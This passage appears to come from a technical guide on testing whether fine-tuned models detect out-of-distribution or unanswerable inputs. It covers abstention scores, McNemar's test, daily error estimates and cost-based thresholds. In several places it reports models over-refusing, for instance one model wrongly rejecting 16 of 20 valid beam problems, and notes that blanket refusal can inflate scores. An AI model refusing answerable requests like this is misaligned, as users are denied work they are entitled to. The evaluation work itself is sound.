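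| Another domain | A picture of a house number | A cake recipe |
| Unanswerable within the domain | A lesion too blurred to diagnose | The delivery address in a contract that doesn't exist |
| Familiar and answerable | A melanoma from the usual clinic | The delivery address in a known contract |

Wang and colleagues built separate tests of this sort for ImageNet classifiers. They took new classes from a larger version of ImageNet and tested changes of style with corrupted images and artistic renditions of the known classes.

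The developer also has to decide beforehand which responses count as correct. The *Minecraft* test did not count denying that a feature exists as abstention. Under that rule, the Command A model abstained on 69.7% of the questions about new features and the Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%. Counting denials as abstentions would have raised the rates to 72.0% and 73.9%, removing almost all of the difference.

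A test needs answerable inputs too, because a model can score better simply by refusing more. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama chat model on factual questions, then compared ways to restore its willingness to abstain. One method, rehearsal, raised the F1 score on questions with false premises from 56.5% to 67.1%, but a model that refuses every question scores 66.7% if half of them are unanswerable. After rehearsal, the model refused unanswerable questions only 2.3 percentage points more often than answerable ones, down from 23.3 points before.

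Finally, the wording shouldn't reveal which questions are unanswerable. Thakur and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell their two sets of questions apart by wording alone. With the names of game items removed, its AUROC was 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Finding the cause

If the specialist's AUROC matches the base model's but it accepts more OOD inputs at the base model's threshold, the likely cause is a prior shift. This check works only if the scores have the same scale before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning often changes the scale of feature distances, so a Mahalanobis threshold set on the base model may not be valid for the specialist.

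For a language model, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, define a score with a natural threshold:

$$\Delta(x)=z_{\text{answer}}(x)-z_{\text{abstain}}(x)$$

Here $z_{\text{abstain}}$ is the highest logit among tokens that typically begin an abstention, and $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the highest logit among all other tokens. The sign of Δ matched whether the model then answered (positive) or abstained (negative) in 97.6% of cases. A prior shift would raise every margin by a similar amount.

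Nguyen and colleagues measured this margin in ten general chat models. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 81.1%, but 27% of the unanswerable questions fell on the "answer" side. A specialist that answers despite an internal sign that a question is unanswerable may therefore have inherited the problem from its base model, which is another reason to test the base model.

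If the AUROC falls, feature distortion is the most likely cause, but the developer should try a second score before concluding that the model has lost the information needed to recognize unfamiliar inputs. With ResNet-50, for example, the nearest-neighbour score avoided most of the drop in AUROC seen with the maximum logit.

If a model's internal scores still separate answerable from unanswerable inputs but it answers both, behaviour cloning is the likely cause. Shi and colleagues trained linear probes on the base model's internal states to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, then applied them without retraining to the fine-tuned model. The AUROC remained high, even though the model had become much less likely to abstain. This kind of test addresses a question that Shen and colleagues' plots of final-layer activations left open, although the two studies used different training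 data. However, the probes may be detecting unusual wording in false-premise questions, which could be present in either model's internal states, rather than whether a question is answerable.

Shi and colleagues also found that abstention recovered substantially after 60 training steps on data that included refusals. They take this as further evidence that the model was still aware of what it didn't know, but it is weaker evidence than the probes. In their main comparison, this kind of training raised the F1 score on false-premise questions to 68.6%, but the gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions narrowed slightly, from 23.3 to 20.9 points. At least some of the recovery on those questions therefore came from the model becoming more willing to refuse in general.

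A developer without access to a model's internal states can ask the model whether a request is valid. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave Claude Opus 5 engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. When they asked for a full solution, it accepted 21 of 40 physically impossible designs. When they asked only whether the stated load or speed was possible, it rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the valid ones. If a specialist passes the direct question but fails the full task, while its base model passes both, the specialist can probably still recognize invalid requests but no longer acts on that ability in the full task.

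### How many inputs the test needs

Suppose a developer runs 400 OOD inputs through both models.

| | Specialist rejects | Specialist accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model rejects | 200 | 48 |
| Base model accepts | 12 | 140 |

The rejection rate falls from 62% to 53%, a net loss of 9 points. Only the 60 inputs on which the models disagree are informative about the change. McNemar's test asks whether those disagreements split more unevenly than coin tosses would. With *b* inputs rejected only by the base model and *c* only by the specialist, the statistic, as *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives it, is

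$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(48-12)^2}{60}=21.6$$

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If fine-tuning had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about three times in a million. The 95% confidence interval for the loss is roughly 5 to 13 points.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it controls for how difficult each item is, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) explains. If the 62% and 53% had come from two separate sets of 400 inputs, the equivalent statistic would be only 6.6.

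When there are few disagreements, an exact calculation is safer than this formula. In one of Yang and Wang's experiments, clearer instructions raised the number of impossible beams that Opus 5 rejected from 0 to 5 out of 20. All five disagreements went the same way, but five fair coin tosses would all match with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, so the result is not significant at the 5% level. Significance at that level requires at least six disagreements, and six are enough only if they all go the same way.

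Testing many kinds of input with several scores also increases the chance of a false discovery. When Yang and Wang announced a penalty for wrong answers, Opus 5's rejections of impossible disks rose from 9 of 18 to 18 of 18. After they corrected for running 40 such tests, the *p*-value was 0.14.

A model that rejects all 300 OOD inputs in a test could still accept about 1% of inputs of that kind. If its true acceptance rate is *p*, the chance that it accepts none of 300 is $(1-p)^{300}$, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. In general, zero acceptances in *n* trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 rejections in a row.

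The rule assumes independent inputs of the kind users will send. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions would be much weaker evidence than 300 independent questions. *In or Out?* (2023) adds that for many applications no fixed distribution can represent the OOD inputs a system will meet. A limit estimated from questions about recipes, for example, may not hold for questions about leases.

### From error rates to daily errors

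Suppose a service receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 200 (2%) are OOD and 9,800 are familiar. The table uses the average error rates that Chen and colleagues measured for RoBERTa under non-semantic shift, before and after fine-tuning.

| | Base model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 29.90% | 80.95% |
| OOD inputs accepted per day | 60 | 162 |
| OOD inputs rejected per day | 140 | 38 |
| Familiar inputs wrongly rejected per day | 490 | 490 |
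| Share of rejections that are correct | 22% | 7% |

FPR95 fixes the share of familiar inputs wrongly rejected at 5%, so the two models wrongly reject the same number. Anyone applying a published figure this way should check how the paper defines FPR95, because Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat OOD inputs as the positive class. In those papers, FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that a detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs.

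The last row depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are. If π is their share of all inputs, *d* the share of them that the detector rejects and *a* the share of familiar inputs it rejects, the share of rejections that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)a}$$

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) used one OOD test input for every five familiar ones. At that ratio, 74% of the base model's rejections and 43% of the specialist's would be correct. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports a similar problem with detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, nearly nine in ten alerts from its combined detector would be false.

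A person reviewing the specialist's rejections would find about 13 familiar inputs for every OOD one, compared with 3.5 for the base model. Reviewers may reasonably start to assume that every rejection is a mistake. If they approved every rejected input, all 200 OOD inputs would get past the safeguard.

The 2% is uncertain. If a developer labels 500 random inputs by hand and finds that 10 are OOD, the true share could plausibly be from 1.1% to 3.6%, which means the specialist would accept between about 90 and 295 OOD inputs a day.

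Accepting an OOD input also doesn't always lead to a harmful error. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) found that image classifiers often label OOD inputs correctly, except when the input belongs to a new class, so no label fits. Even a perfect OOD detector would miss errors on familiar inputs. If the specialist is 95% accurate on the 9,310 familiar inputs it accepts, it gets about 466 of them wrong, nearly three times the 162 OOD inputs it accepts.

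### Setting the threshold by cost

Accepting 95% of familiar inputs is a convention for comparing detectors, and it may be a poor choice for a particular service. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the rule with the lowest expected cost. It rejects an input *x* when

$$r(x)+(c_A-c_C)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})}>c_R$$

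Here $c_A$ is the loss from accepting an OOD input, $c_C$ the loss from correctly rejecting one, and $c_R$ the loss from needlessly rejecting a familiar one. The term $r(x)$ is the expected loss from the model's mistakes if the input is familiar, so the rule also rejects familiar inputs that are too hard.

Suppose $r(x)$ and $c_C$ are zero and 2% of inputs are OOD. If accepting an OOD input is 10 times as bad as rejecting a familiar one, the system should reject any input at least 4.9 times as likely among OOD inputs as among familiar ones. If it is 100 times as bad, the cutoff falls to 0.49.

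Without that likelihood ratio, developers can still use test data to compare the total harm from errors at different thresholds. In the example above, the base model's detector rejects 140 OOD inputs a day that would otherwise be accepted, but it also causes 490 needless rejections. It is worth using if accepting an OOD input does more than 3.5 times as much harm as a needless rejection. The specialist's detector catches only 38 OOD inputs for the same number of needless rejections, so accepting one would have to do more than about 13 times as much harm. If it did only 10 times as much, using the specialist's detector at this threshold would do more harm than good.

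A looser threshold might be better. Suppose a threshold that accepts 99% of familiar inputs lets 100 of the 200 OOD inputs past the base model's detector. Needless rejections fall from 490 to 98, but 40 more OOD inputs get through. The looser threshold does less total harm as long as accepting an OOD input is less than 9.8 times as harmful as needlessly rejecting a familiar one.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend using one threshold for all OOD test sets and choosing it without those sets, because a deployed system can't adjust its threshold to each kind of unfamiliar input. In their test, with a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of familiar photographs, the image detector ODIN missed 4.3% of the images in one OOD set and 50.9% of the house-number images in another.

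If a language model answers in words, a developer can state in the prompt how answers will be scored. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering then has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points.

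Yang and Wang tried that 9-point penalty with mixed results. With it, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 5, with no false alarms. But Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly rejected 16 of 20 valid beams, up from none. A developer who adds such an instruction should therefore repeat the test on answerable inputs.
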